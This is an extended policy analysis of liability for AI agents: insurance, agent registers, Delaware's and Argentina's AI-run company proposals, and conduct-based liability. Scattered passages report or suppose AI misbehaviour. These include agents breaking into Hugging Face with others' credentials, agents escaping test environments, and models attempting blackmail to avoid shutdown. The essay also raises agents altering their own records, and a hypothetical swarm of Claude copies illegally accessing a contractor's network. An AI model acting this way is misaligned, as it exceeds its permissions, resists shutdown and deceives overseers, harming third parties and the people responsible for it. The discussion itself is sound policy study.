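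Some insurers check an agent before they cover it. AIUC requires certification against AIUC-1, its own standard for agent safety and reliability, and third parties test the agent every quarter. AIUC's founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that the standard resembles SOC-2, a security certificate that software start-ups show to business customers. Kvist, whose company sells agent insurance, also predicted that the market for it would reach $500 billion by 2030.

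Connecticut has authorised a certification pilot, starting in July 2027, in which the state can license up to five independent bodies to verify AI systems. Firms whose systems pass could use the result as evidence in court. A CSIS study favours such bodies, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the study.

### Pricing an agent with no history

The main objection to any insurance requirement is that insurers do not know what to charge. They normally start from the expected cost of claims, which is the number of claims per insured item multiplied by the average payment. They have hardly any data on either for AI agents.

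The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and warned that their answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". The losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted a 978% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. But insurers can't tell from that count how many lawsuits ended in payment or how many systems were in use.

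*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three parts outright, including those covering the largest possible loss and what insurers know about their customers' use of AI. An insurer that cannot tell careful deployers from careless ones must charge them the same price, which gives the careless ones the most reason to buy. Firms may also become less careful once they are insured.

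Werbach replies that registration would create the information an insurance market needs. Suppose insurers know that price-collecting agents caused 20 claims last year, averaging $60,000. The expected cost per agent was $120 if 10,000 such agents were running, but $1.20 if a million were. Insurers need a register to know which figure is right. They could then set a sensible premium, more deployers could afford cover, and data from their claims would improve the next year's estimates. Werbach expects this cycle to sustain itself without a government mandate.

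A register could also show how losses might cluster. If an insurer covers 5,000 agents and 4,000 of them run on the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. If each entry named the agent's model, as Hadfield and colleagues suggest, the insurer could see this concentration before selling the policies. It could then refuse some of the business or buy reinsurance, though reinsurers might be exposed to the same model through other insurers.

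Registration provides data on the number of agents, but someone still has to report what went wrong and what it cost. CSIS proposes voluntary anonymous reporting, modeled on American aviation, where pilots and controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year in return for some protection from penalties. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, think regulators should require standard incident data rather than wait for insurers to collect it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records, so evidence from the agent itself should be treated with care.

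The data would also go out of date quickly. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read email and execute commands. It became popular with programmers in late January 2026, and by March they had given it more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. An insurer could learn very little about such an agent from 2025 claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July industry study, accepts that traditional actuarial methods will struggle to keep up. Its 37 co-authors, who include staff of AIUC, OpenAI and Anthropic, want insurers to rely more on technical standards and continuous monitoring. They think cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

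The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Insurers can start offering coverage before they have good data by keeping limits low, as they have done with AI. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS.

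The lack of data is therefore a stronger objection to high compulsory limits than to modest ones. An insurer that caps each policy at $1 million can survive some bad guesses about ordinary claims, as long as not too many of its customers depend on the same model. Legislators could start with that limit and raise it as reports accumulate.

Werbach's voluntary cycle has a different weakness. The first deployers to register and insure would probably be careful firms with assets to protect, so their insurance claims would be poor evidence of the risks other deployers pose. A company with only $10,000 in assets has much less reason to buy insurance, and it would probably stay outside the scheme unless the law or its customers required it to join.

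## The case for registering companies run by AI

A bond or an insurance policy can pay for damage an agent causes, but the money belongs to somebody else because an agent cannot own anything. Some legal scholars and legislators therefore want agents to act through a registered company with its own assets. An injured person could then sue the company without first working out which piece of software did the damage.

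Arbel and colleagues make the theoretical case for companies run by AI. In 2026, Delaware legislators and Argentina's government drafted laws that would permit them.

### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts the Claude app's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the agents consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a group of small open-source agents tests the router and looks for nearby access points. The connection gets faster, but three months later two FBI agents arrive and explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, which is a federal crime.

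The user tries to find out what happened. A Claude agent with an unfamiliar build number approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it. The small open-source agents no longer exist. The company behind an outside mapping service insists its AIs only pass on data from users. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there were. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

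"Thin identity" means tying each of an agent's actions to a human who can answer for it. Chan and colleagues proposed agent IDs for this purpose. Arbel and colleagues add that some people will actively hide the connection. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability, so they have a reason to keep its actions hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or forming a shell company.

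They argue that even a perfect record of deployers would not be enough. They imagine a law that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees committed murder. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff but can't watch everyone constantly, whereas the employee can choose not to commit the murder. Similarly, deployers can choose and instruct an agent carefully and still fail to predict what it will do, and checking every decision could cost more than the agent is worth.

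Developers cannot remove this uncertainty through training. They reward good outputs, penalise bad ones and hope the model has learned the intended lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy may conclude that urinating in the bedroom is allowed.

They therefore want the law to penalize the agent itself for misconduct. This requires "thick identity", a way to pick out an AI actor that lasts over time and has a consistent set of goals. A system that plans towards a goal should avoid actions that set the goal back, whether or not it is conscious, but a penalty on some other system will not deter it. An ID for each running copy would help little, since a copy may last only seconds and share its goal with hundreds of others.

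### One company for many copies

The solution Arbel and colleagues propose is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An identifiable human owns the A-corp and receives a secure digital certificate that is unique to it.
2. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can then make the company do anything the law allows.
3. The manager gives other AIs narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $500 on cloud computing.
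4. A supplier checks the certificate before making a deal. If it is valid, the deal binds the company, and the supplier can trace the owner.

Under registration, the law would count companies instead of copies of a model. If seventeen copies acted under one company's certificate, a supplier would be dealing with one legal actor, whether or not the copies are separate agents in a philosophical sense.

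Like Hadfield's buyer checks, this works best for contracts. The web requests that brought down the dental clinic's booking system would have carried no certificate, so if only acts with a certificate count as the company's, the clinic would be no better off. Legislators could avoid this by making an A-corp responsible for everything its AIs do with its computing power, whether or not they present the certificate. Providers of computing power would then have to record which company was using it.

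### Why an AI manager might protect the company's money

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to respond to the threat of lawsuits because of what they call the "resource constraint thesis". An AI needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal. If it can hold these only through an A-corp, damages against the company leave the AI with fewer resources.

Suppose an A-corp has $2 million, and its manager could earn an extra $50,000 by ignoring a website's limits on automated requests. Doing so has a 10% chance of causing damage that would cost the company $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000, twice the gain, so the manager has reason to respect the limits even if it doesn't value obeying the law. If the company had only $10,000, the expected loss would be at most $1,000, and ignoring the limits would be profitable. The thesis therefore depends on how much the company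 has to lose.

The same reasoning is supposed to solve the problem of thick identity. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose the company's assets, so it has reason to test and audit the AIs it uses. Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose managers get this wrong to run out of money and computing power, leaving mainly companies that pursue one coherent set of goals.

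No A-corp exists yet, so this remains a prediction, and it rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that AIs can get resources only by lawful means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 owned nothing, yet they ran code on the company's servers with other people's credentials. The other is that a company's failure matters to the AI managing it. If a copy can pursue the same goal through another company the next day, bankruptcy may be only a minor setback for the AI.

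The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued instead for banning companies run by algorithms. LoPucki thought they would be useful mostly for crime and might move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose requirements on access to things such companies cannot easily do without, including American markets and computing power. Their proposal depends on such requirements because they don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily.

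### Delaware's test programme

The draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives is more cautious. Each company's test could last up to 24 months. The programme would run for 30 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

A committee would decide on each application, normally within 30 days. Its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and two people with experience developing or using AI. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state laws and licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it. Criminal law, consumer-protection law and liability for damages would still apply.

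An approved company would have a single owner, which could not be another AI-run company, and its manager would have to be an AI agent. The manager would run the business and keep a signed record of every action. If the company had no AI manager, the owner would have to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

The company's internal agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The owner can retrain or replace the agent without changing who the defendant is. This gives a claimant much of what Arbel and colleagues want from an A-corp, and no one has to decide whether a retrained agent is still the same agent.

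Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a neural network. Under the draft, courts would therefore presume that the company knew whatever its agent had stored or could derive from its abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The presumption of knowledge could be extremely broad, since a large language model can derive a great deal from its training.

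The application stays confidential, but the certificate that forms the company is a public record. It names the owner, describes the company's purpose and gives the address of a registered agent, a local person or firm that accepts court papers. The registered agent must already serve more than 50 other entities and keep a staffed office in Delaware. If a claimant can't deliver papers to the registered agent, the Secretary of State accepts them instead. The owner must agree in advance to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts.

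These rules would make an AI-run company much easier to sue than the wholesaler's company in B. However, Arbel and colleagues want the owners to be identifiable humans, and the public certificate may name only another Delaware company as the owner. The registered agent would have contact details for a human who represents the owner, but that person need not own anything or be liable for the company's debts.

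Officials could also halt a test and order the company to dissolve before anyone brought a claim, if they had reasonable grounds to expect a violation of the law or harm to Delaware's residents. Applicants must therefore swear that they can switch the agent off.

### When the owner would have to pay

Section 81-303 of the draft gives the owner limited liability, but how far this protects the owner depends on whether the company is "adequately capitalized". To qualify, it must:

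- be able to continue as a going concern
- have enough capital for its type of business
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due
- have assets worth more than its liabilities, including possible ones such as pending claims, plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets
- hold at least that minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly sell.

If the company met this test when the harm occurred, a claimant could not hold the owner liable just by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument or agent. If it failed the test, the claimant could make those arguments but would still have to persuade the court, because a shortage of capital would not by itself make the owner liable.

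A court could decide that a company with the official minimum in cash still had too little capital for its type of business. The clinic might say this of a company that kept $10,000 in the bank while its agent flooded other people's websites with requests. The court's decision would be hard to predict because the draft doesn't define "sufficient capital".

The exception for wilful breaches of the law applies even to the owner of a well-funded company. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the person *should* have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so a claimant need not prove deliberate lawbreaking. The owner is also liable for causing or allowing the company to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, fell outside its stated purpose. Owners would want to describe the purpose as widely as possible, but the committee could refuse an application that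 was too vague.

Other laws may also make owners liable for their own conduct. If the hosting service had warned the wholesaler that its agent was sending too many requests, and the wholesaler had ignored the warning, the clinic could try to sue the wholesaler for negligence. That claim would be based on the wholesaler's conduct, not its ownership of the company.

Another part of the draft could give claimants much more. The owner must put in enough money at the start for the company to be adequately capitalized, and must add more whenever it falls short. The company's creditors can enforce this duty.

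Suppose the wholesaler runs its agent through a Delaware AI-run company with $10,000 in cash, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $5,000. The clinic wins a judgment for $60,000. To be adequately capitalized again, the company needs assets of more than $65,000, so its owner must add more than $55,000, which gives the company enough to pay the clinic in full.

On this literal reading, the owner would have very little limited liability. A court might instead give more weight to section 81-303 and hold that the duty to add money applies only while the company stays in business, or that it was not meant to make owners pay judgments. Legislators could settle this by adding a sentence that clarifies the duty.

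The wholesaler would also have some protection on either reading. Only a Delaware entity can apply, so the wholesaler, based in country A, would first have to form a Delaware holding company. The duty to add money would fall on the holding company, not directly on the wholesaler. The draft requires applicants to prove that they are themselves adequately capitalized when they apply, but does not require them to remain so.

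### Insurance and closing the company

The draft does not require insurance. It only permits the company to buy cover against liability connected with a person's role as its owner. The committee could require more, since it may add eligibility rules and attach conditions to an approval. For example, it could require an agent with access to the open internet to carry $1 million of cover for harm to strangers. Legislators who wanted such cover in every case would have to write it into the law.

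A claimant may also have to compete with the state and the company's owner for the company's money. The company owes Delaware $1,000 a year in tax, and if it becomes insolvent, the state is paid first. The company must also reimburse its owner for costs the owner incurs because of that role, except in cases of improper payouts or breaches of the owner's duties to the company.

These companies are meant to be temporary, so the timing of a claim also matters. The owner cannot take money out during the test if this would leave the company short of capital, but receives whatever is left after the company dissolves and pays its debts. The company must give claimants it knows about at least 120 days to submit a claim. It can publish a single notice in a Delaware newspaper to bar claims from anyone else who does not sue within three years. A claimant who sues in time can recover from the owner only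 up to the amount the owner received when the company closed.

The clinic is in country C and probably wouldn't read a Delaware newspaper. If it needed more than three years to trace the agent, it could lose its claim without hearing of the deadline. The company can ask a court to decide how much money to set aside for future claims, but it doesn't have to.

Section 8012(c) of the draft would allow Delaware to make agreements with regulators in other states and countries. Companies in Delaware's programme could then operate elsewhere, and Delaware could recognise entities that other governments had authorised. The draft doesn't require those governments to have similar rules on capital or disclosure. The agreements could spread Delaware's standards if its committee insisted on comparable rules, but otherwise a company could get authorised under weaker rules elsewhere and use that authorisation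 to enter Delaware.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentine law currently requires a company's members to be humans or legal entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would change this. The bill would overhaul the country's 1972 companies law, so AI-run companies would become a permanent part of Argentine business law instead of a temporary experiment.

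*Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes two new kinds of company. An automated company would do business through algorithms or AI agents, would need no employees, and would have to include "Automated" in its name. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, would use smart contracts and a blockchain, with special rules for both. In a typical DAO, members vote on decisions and software carries them out.

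The bill would give founders considerable freedom in other ways. They could form a company with electronic signatures, and if they stated no purpose, the company could carry on any lawful business. Any type of company could have a single owner, and one single-owner company could invest in another. Owners could agree in the company's bylaws to settle corporate disputes by arbitration or under foreign law.

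Registrars would have less freedom. Marval reports that public registries could not issue resolutions that restrict the law's provisions or attach conditions to them. If a registrar noticed that automated companies kept closing with unpaid claims, it could not demand a deposit from new ones unless the law provided for this. By contrast, Delaware's committee could add such a condition to its next approval.

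One aim of the reform is to attract business. Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) supports the reform as a way to make Argentina attractive for digital investment. Government officials made a similar case to a Senate committee on 24 June. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that Paula Taddei Farfán, a legal official in the presidency, said the reform would make investment easier and reduce regulatory costs. She argued that the state should stop presuming to know better than business owners how to organise a business.

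### The government's defence

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI-run companies would be dangerous because an AI is good at finding loopholes and cannot go to prison. Milei replied in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing mainly that a company gathers an activity's assets and legal obligations in one place. If AI-run businesses are riskier than others, people need even more to know which assets they can claim. Milei would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

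Milei adds that a registered company is easier to control than an activity with no legal form, because a court can seize its assets, hold it liable or dissolve it. Harari compared AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company, which waged war and governed territory. Milei answers that the Dutch state gave that company its powers, while an automated company would have no such powers and would face the same penalties as any other firm.

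The argument about assets is strong when nobody can find an agent's deployer, or when the deployer has no money. It is weaker when the deployer is a solvent business that would otherwise have run the agent in its own name, because a separate company may leave claimants with a defendant that cannot pay. Milei also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, which he thinks will lead to smaller firms and less concentrated economic power. But smaller firms would usually have fewer assets for claimants to collect.

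Milei finds a contradiction in Harari's position on punishment. Harari worries that an AI will be reckless because it cannot go to prison, but he also thinks an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concludes that an AI would have more to lose than a human executive and would probably take fewer risks. Arbel and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting A-corps to obey the law.

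But an AI that wanted to keep its company in business would not always do so lawfully. It might be careful until the company faced a claim large enough to bankrupt it, and then hide evidence or move the money. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail, apparently to avoid being shut down.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented the bill to the Senate committee and said there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). This puts the burden of proof on the critics, which is reasonable for an activity with a long record, such as running an ordinary company, but AI-run companies have no record that either side could use.

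### The government's retreat

The June hearing ended without a committee report, and the debate stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived the bill (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). About a week later the government dropped the idea of companies with no human involvement, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported on 19 August.

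Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, told the committee that every automated company would need someone responsible for it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that she spoke of "physical" persons (humans), but also said that the management body should include at least one legal entity able to control the automated systems. This matters because a human manager could be personally liable, while a legal entity might be another company with few assets. The bill was still before the committee on 20 August.

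A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also provide for automated companies and DAOs, with registration within 24 hours. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it has rules on identifying companies' real owners.

The table compares the Delaware draft with the Argentine government's bill as first submitted.

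| | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Legal setting | Temporary test programme | General companies law |
| Manager | An AI agent | AI agents or other algorithms may run the business |
| Owners | One, which cannot be another AI-run company | One is enough, and single-owner companies may invest in each other |
| Purpose | Must be described in reasonable detail | Any lawful business if none is stated |
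| Name | Must include "AIC" or the full term | Must include "Automated" |
| Officials' powers | May refuse an application, add conditions or stop a test | Registries may not add conditions to the law |
| Choice of law | Delaware law for contracts unless they provide otherwise | Bylaws may choose foreign law for corporate disputes |

Argentina's original bill would be more attractive to someone who wants to start an AI-run company quickly and change its business freely. Delaware requires more information and supervises the company more closely, which might reassure potential customers. The clinic would also benefit from Delaware's rules, but the wholesaler would choose where to register, and it would have a commercial reason to choose Delaware only if its customers cared about the difference.

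## The case that registries would shelter deployers

If a deployer can choose between Delaware, Argentina and country B, it may well choose the one with the least demanding requirements. Critics of open ship registries have long made this complaint about shipowners. With agents, the fear is that a deployer would get limited liability and an official certificate, while people harmed by its agents would learn little more than the name of a company with no assets. Some lawyers think courts can hold deployers and developers liable for their conduct without any register.

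### How an agent register could become a flag of convenience

The argument runs as follows:

1. The deployer picks the register. An agent has no crew or factory to move, so its deployer can use any country that offers an online form.
2. The registering country earns fees or attracts investment with each new entry, which gives it a reason to keep its terms easy.
3. Most of the harm falls in other countries, whose residents have no vote where the agent is registered.
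4. Rival registers match the easiest terms because deployers would otherwise leave.
5. The certificate makes the agent look respectable, so services admit it and customers trust it.

Lynn LoPucki, the law professor who wanted to ban companies run by algorithms, made a large part of this argument in 2018. LoPucki wrote that a single government would find it almost impossible to control such companies, because governments compete to sell company charters and companies can easily move from one country's law to another's. A company would also give an algorithm a legal identity, which could let the algorithm trade without anyone noticing that no human was in charge.

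The historian Yuval Noah Harari adds that an AI could choose the jurisdiction itself. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI-run companies would become experts in legal loopholes and regulatory arbitrage. An agent could compare the rules of many countries every month and move when they changed, whereas a human owner has to pay a lawyer to compare them.

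Argentina has openly competed for this business. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), President Javier Milei offered investors unregulated AI, a new type of company and competitive taxes. Shareholders could choose which country's corporate governance law applied, but would have to disclose the company's ultimate owners. Uki Goñi, in The Nerve (2026), called the plan a "tax haven" for non-human corporations. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, smaller places such as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already recognise organisations run through software. The Marshall Islands also has one of the world's largest open ship registries.

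The third and fourth steps are inferences from shipping, because no agent register has yet had to compete for customers with a cheaper one. The fifth also draws on shipping, though TRUSTe's privacy seals are a closer precedent.

Country B might see no reason to change. Suppose it registers 50,000 agents for $200 a year each, earning $10 million a year. If one agent in a thousand causes a loss like the clinic's each year, 50 victims are each left with $50,000 in uncompensated losses, or $2.5 million in all. B could compensate them all from its fees and keep $7.5 million, but the victims live elsewhere, so its government has little to gain by paying them.

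The average agent in this example causes only $50 of unpaid losses a year, so its deployer would gain little by registering abroad. Deployers of risky agents would gain much more. An agent with a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $60,000 loss does $6,000 of expected annual damage, of which a company with only $10,000 would expect to pay $1,000. An insurer in country A that knew the risk would charge at least $6,000 a year for full cover. The deployer would save about $5,000 a year by registering in B without insurance, so B's register would tend to attract agents that are more dangerous than average.

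### Why customers might accept a bad register

One objection is that people who deal with B-registered agents would learn to distrust B's certificates. A seller that had lost money to one of these agents would ask the next one to pay in advance. Careful deployers might then pay more to join a stricter register to show that they can be trusted.

This would work where the person checking the register is the one who could lose money. But a seller that has already been paid has no financial reason to ask whether the buyer's agent could compensate a dental clinic in another country. It may even prefer the B-registered buyer, whose costs are lower. Markets could therefore reject registers that lead to unpaid invoices but still accept those that leave third parties without compensation.

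Hosting services and payment companies have more reason to be strict, because a badly behaved agent can disrupt their other customers or leave them with the cost of fraud. If a few large ones refused B's certificates, registering there would lose much of its value. But new registers with equally easy terms could soon open elsewhere.

Governments could also refuse recognition. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI non-conscious, ban legal personhood for it or include related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. But a ban on AI personhood might not keep out an AI-run company from elsewhere, because its owner could argue that the company, not the AI, is the legal person.

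Whether a registry would shelter deployers also depends on what registration gives them. The wholesaler could form a $10,000 company in B today, without any agent register. A register that only recorded that company's name would not harm the clinic, but the clinic could be worse off if registration limited the wholesaler's liability, or if hosting services gave registered agents faster access and let them send more requests.

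An American case shows how much limited liability can matter. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California found that the law could treat a DAO as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so the DAO's members could face claims on their own property. PYMNTS reports that Milei cited the case in support of his new type of company. A claimant might draw the opposite conclusion, since the lack of a company left the members exposed to those claims.

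### The critics of AI-run companies

Harari's concern about accountability begins with human executives, who fear ten years in prison even more than their company's bankruptcy. Milei answers that courts can seize a company's assets or dissolve it. This doesn't fully address the concern, because companies already face those penalties, and their human managers can also go to prison.

For an injured person, it matters more whether a human behind the company would still have to pay. Harari wrote that these companies could act without the involvement or liability of any human being. Press accounts differ on whether the original bill would have allowed this. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported in July that the bill still required a human "on the hook" for the company's debts, while iProfesional reported in August that it required no responsible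 person. The government promised that month to add one, which suggests that the original wording was at best unclear.

Harari also fears that AI-run companies would gain political power. He calls legal personality an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems, and says these companies could presumably donate to election campaigns. He cites the Dutch East India Company, which captured the port of Jayakarta in 1619, burned it and built Batavia in its place. The company then ruled an Asian empire for the benefit of its shareholders. Harari wrote that countries that give AIs legal personality risk becoming "not a company-state, but an AI-state" (translation by the Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

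That is very different from a clinic's $60,000 claim, but the example fits part of the flag-of-convenience argument because shareholders in Amsterdam profited while people in Jayakarta suffered the violence. A small country that came to depend on registration fees might also find it hard to refuse the companies that paid them.

Experts who spoke to the Spanish news agency EFE in September 2026 were harsher. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Hernandez, 2026) quotes Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, as saying that giving an autonomous AI legal personality was irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps the last idea humanity would have. Soria was warning about AI in general more than about who would pay for ordinary damage.

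The bill drew on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who heads the satellite company Satellogic. His design included supervisory bodies, insurance, an off-switch and a committee of humans who would be jointly liable with the company. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist, told EFE that the bill did not specify these safeguards and called it "un delirio" (madness). Legislators could meet his objection by amending the bill. Of the safeguards, joint liability would help claimants most, because they could sue the committee members as well as the company.

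Another Argentine AI specialist, in a post quoted by PYMNTS, described the plan as "human gains, social harm and responsibility shifted onto machines". *The Economist* also criticised the plan in August. La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026) described the article as a furious attack, but Milei shared it on social media, apparently pleased by the attention.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a different objection. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he warned that people would start to believe AIs were conscious and then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. When Harari criticised Milei's plan in June 2026, Suleyman replied "Agreed" and urged great care. *On Suleyman's Conjecture* (Battelle, 2026) quotes a September essay in which he described AIs as "internally hollow" and said they must go on serving goals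 that humans set. By November he was willing to consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness, according to *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026).

Consciousness has little to do with whether a deployer escapes liability. Ordinary companies have legal personality though nobody thinks they have feelings, so legislators could allow AI-run companies even if Suleyman is right about AI minds. His warning has a more limited bearing on registers, which is that people who come to think of an agent as a person may blame it for the damage and pay less attention to whoever deployed it.

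### Liability that follows conduct

Some lawyers would leave registration aside and ask who did what. The clinic might use any of three existing kinds of claim:

- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. A court could treat the wholesaler's agent in the same way.
- Negligence requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. The wholesaler might be negligent if it set no limit on how many requests its agent could send.
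- Product liability makes the producer pay for harm from a defective product. Here the claim would be against the developer, if the fault lay in the model.

The wholesaler's $10,000 company would not protect it from a claim about its own carelessness, whatever B's register said.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) defends this approach. Herbosch finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products and requires only targeted changes to liability law, although many scholars argue that it is too opaque and unpredictable for the existing law. Proving that an AI system caused a loss can be difficult, for example, but courts already face the same problem in medical negligence cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment.

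Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American law, a producer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was, but a claimant alleging a design defect often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That would be very hard to show for a neural network, so the outcome of a case could depend on the classification.

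Vicarious liability needs more adaptation. An employer is normally liable because the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. Herbosch cites Mihailis Diamantis's earlier "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. Under such a model, a court might ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if an employee had done it.

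The EU's AI Act also assigns some duties according to conduct. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the wholesaler adapted its price-collecting agent to screen job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to supply information and technical help. But Article 25 does not itself provide for compensation, and the agent that disrupted the clinic's bookings would probably not count as high-risk.

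The clinic's claim could also fail because it lost only money. Courts in England, Germany and much of the United States are reluctant to award damages for carelessness when the victim has suffered a financial loss but no injury or property damage. If country C has a similar rule, the clinic might lose even if the defendant was known, solvent and careless. A register would not solve this problem, but a law making deployers liable for such losses would.

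### The American debate in 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI official, has made a similar argument.

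Whether existing law makes anyone liable is less certain. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI, for instance, had not intended its agents to leave their test environment when they broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the 2024 report on insuring AI risks, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and existing law might hold no one liable. It is also unclear whether the firm that built the model or the business that used it is to blame.

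On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, instructed AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and to put right any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. So even a government that wanted to rely on lawsuits needed information from the companies.

Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that would change who is liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would make even a careful developer liable for the harm.

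Developer liability appeals to claimants because the developers of the most capable models are few, well known and mostly rich. The clinic could pursue the developer instead of the company in B. But it would still need to find out which model the agent ran on, and Hugging Face's experts did not know that when they first announced the break-in. Deployers might also take less care if they expected the developer to pay.

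*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on 2 December by the law and security journal Just Security, still finds essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially concerning model developers.

### Finding an anonymous deployer without a register

Anyone who wants to do without registers has to explain how the clinic would learn whom to sue. The best answer is that other companies often know already. An agent usually runs on rented servers, and many agents also use a developer's model over the internet, so the companies providing these services have to bill someone.

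American courts let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask for an order requiring an internet or server company to identify its customer. English courts can make a similar order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order after a 1974 case, against an innocent party whose services a wrongdoer has used. A claimant may learn more from such an order than from a register. B's register would give the clinic the name of a company with $10,000, but the server bill might show that the wholesaler had paid.

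However, this takes time and money. Each company in the chain may be in a different country, and some will have deleted their records by the time an order arrives. Suppose tracing the deployer and suing would cost the clinic $30,000, with a 40% chance of recovering the full $60,000. The expected recovery is $24,000, which is less than the cost, so the claim isn't worth bringing. A register that identified the right person for $50 would make it worth bringing if that raised the chance of success or cut the legal costs enough.

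Some deployers would leave no customer record, because they could run an open-weight model on their own computers and hide their network addresses. A register would rarely help against them either, since they would be unlikely to sign up.

Legislators could combine a register with liability for conduct. Country C could require every agent operating there to carry an ID from a register C had approved, while leaving deployers fully liable for what their agents do. Deployers of unregistered agents could be liable even without proof of carelessness. The wholesaler would then gain no legal protection in C by registering in B. But such a law would give up the limited liability that Werbach proposes as a reward for registering, so it would have to rely on penalties and on customers who check for IDs to get firms to register.

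## Whether a registered defendant could pay

Even if country C made deployers fully liable for their agents, the dental clinic might win its case and find that the company in B is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay. Economists who study this problem worry about the unpaid victim and also about how a firm behaves when it knows it cannot lose more than it owns.

### Too little care and too much risk

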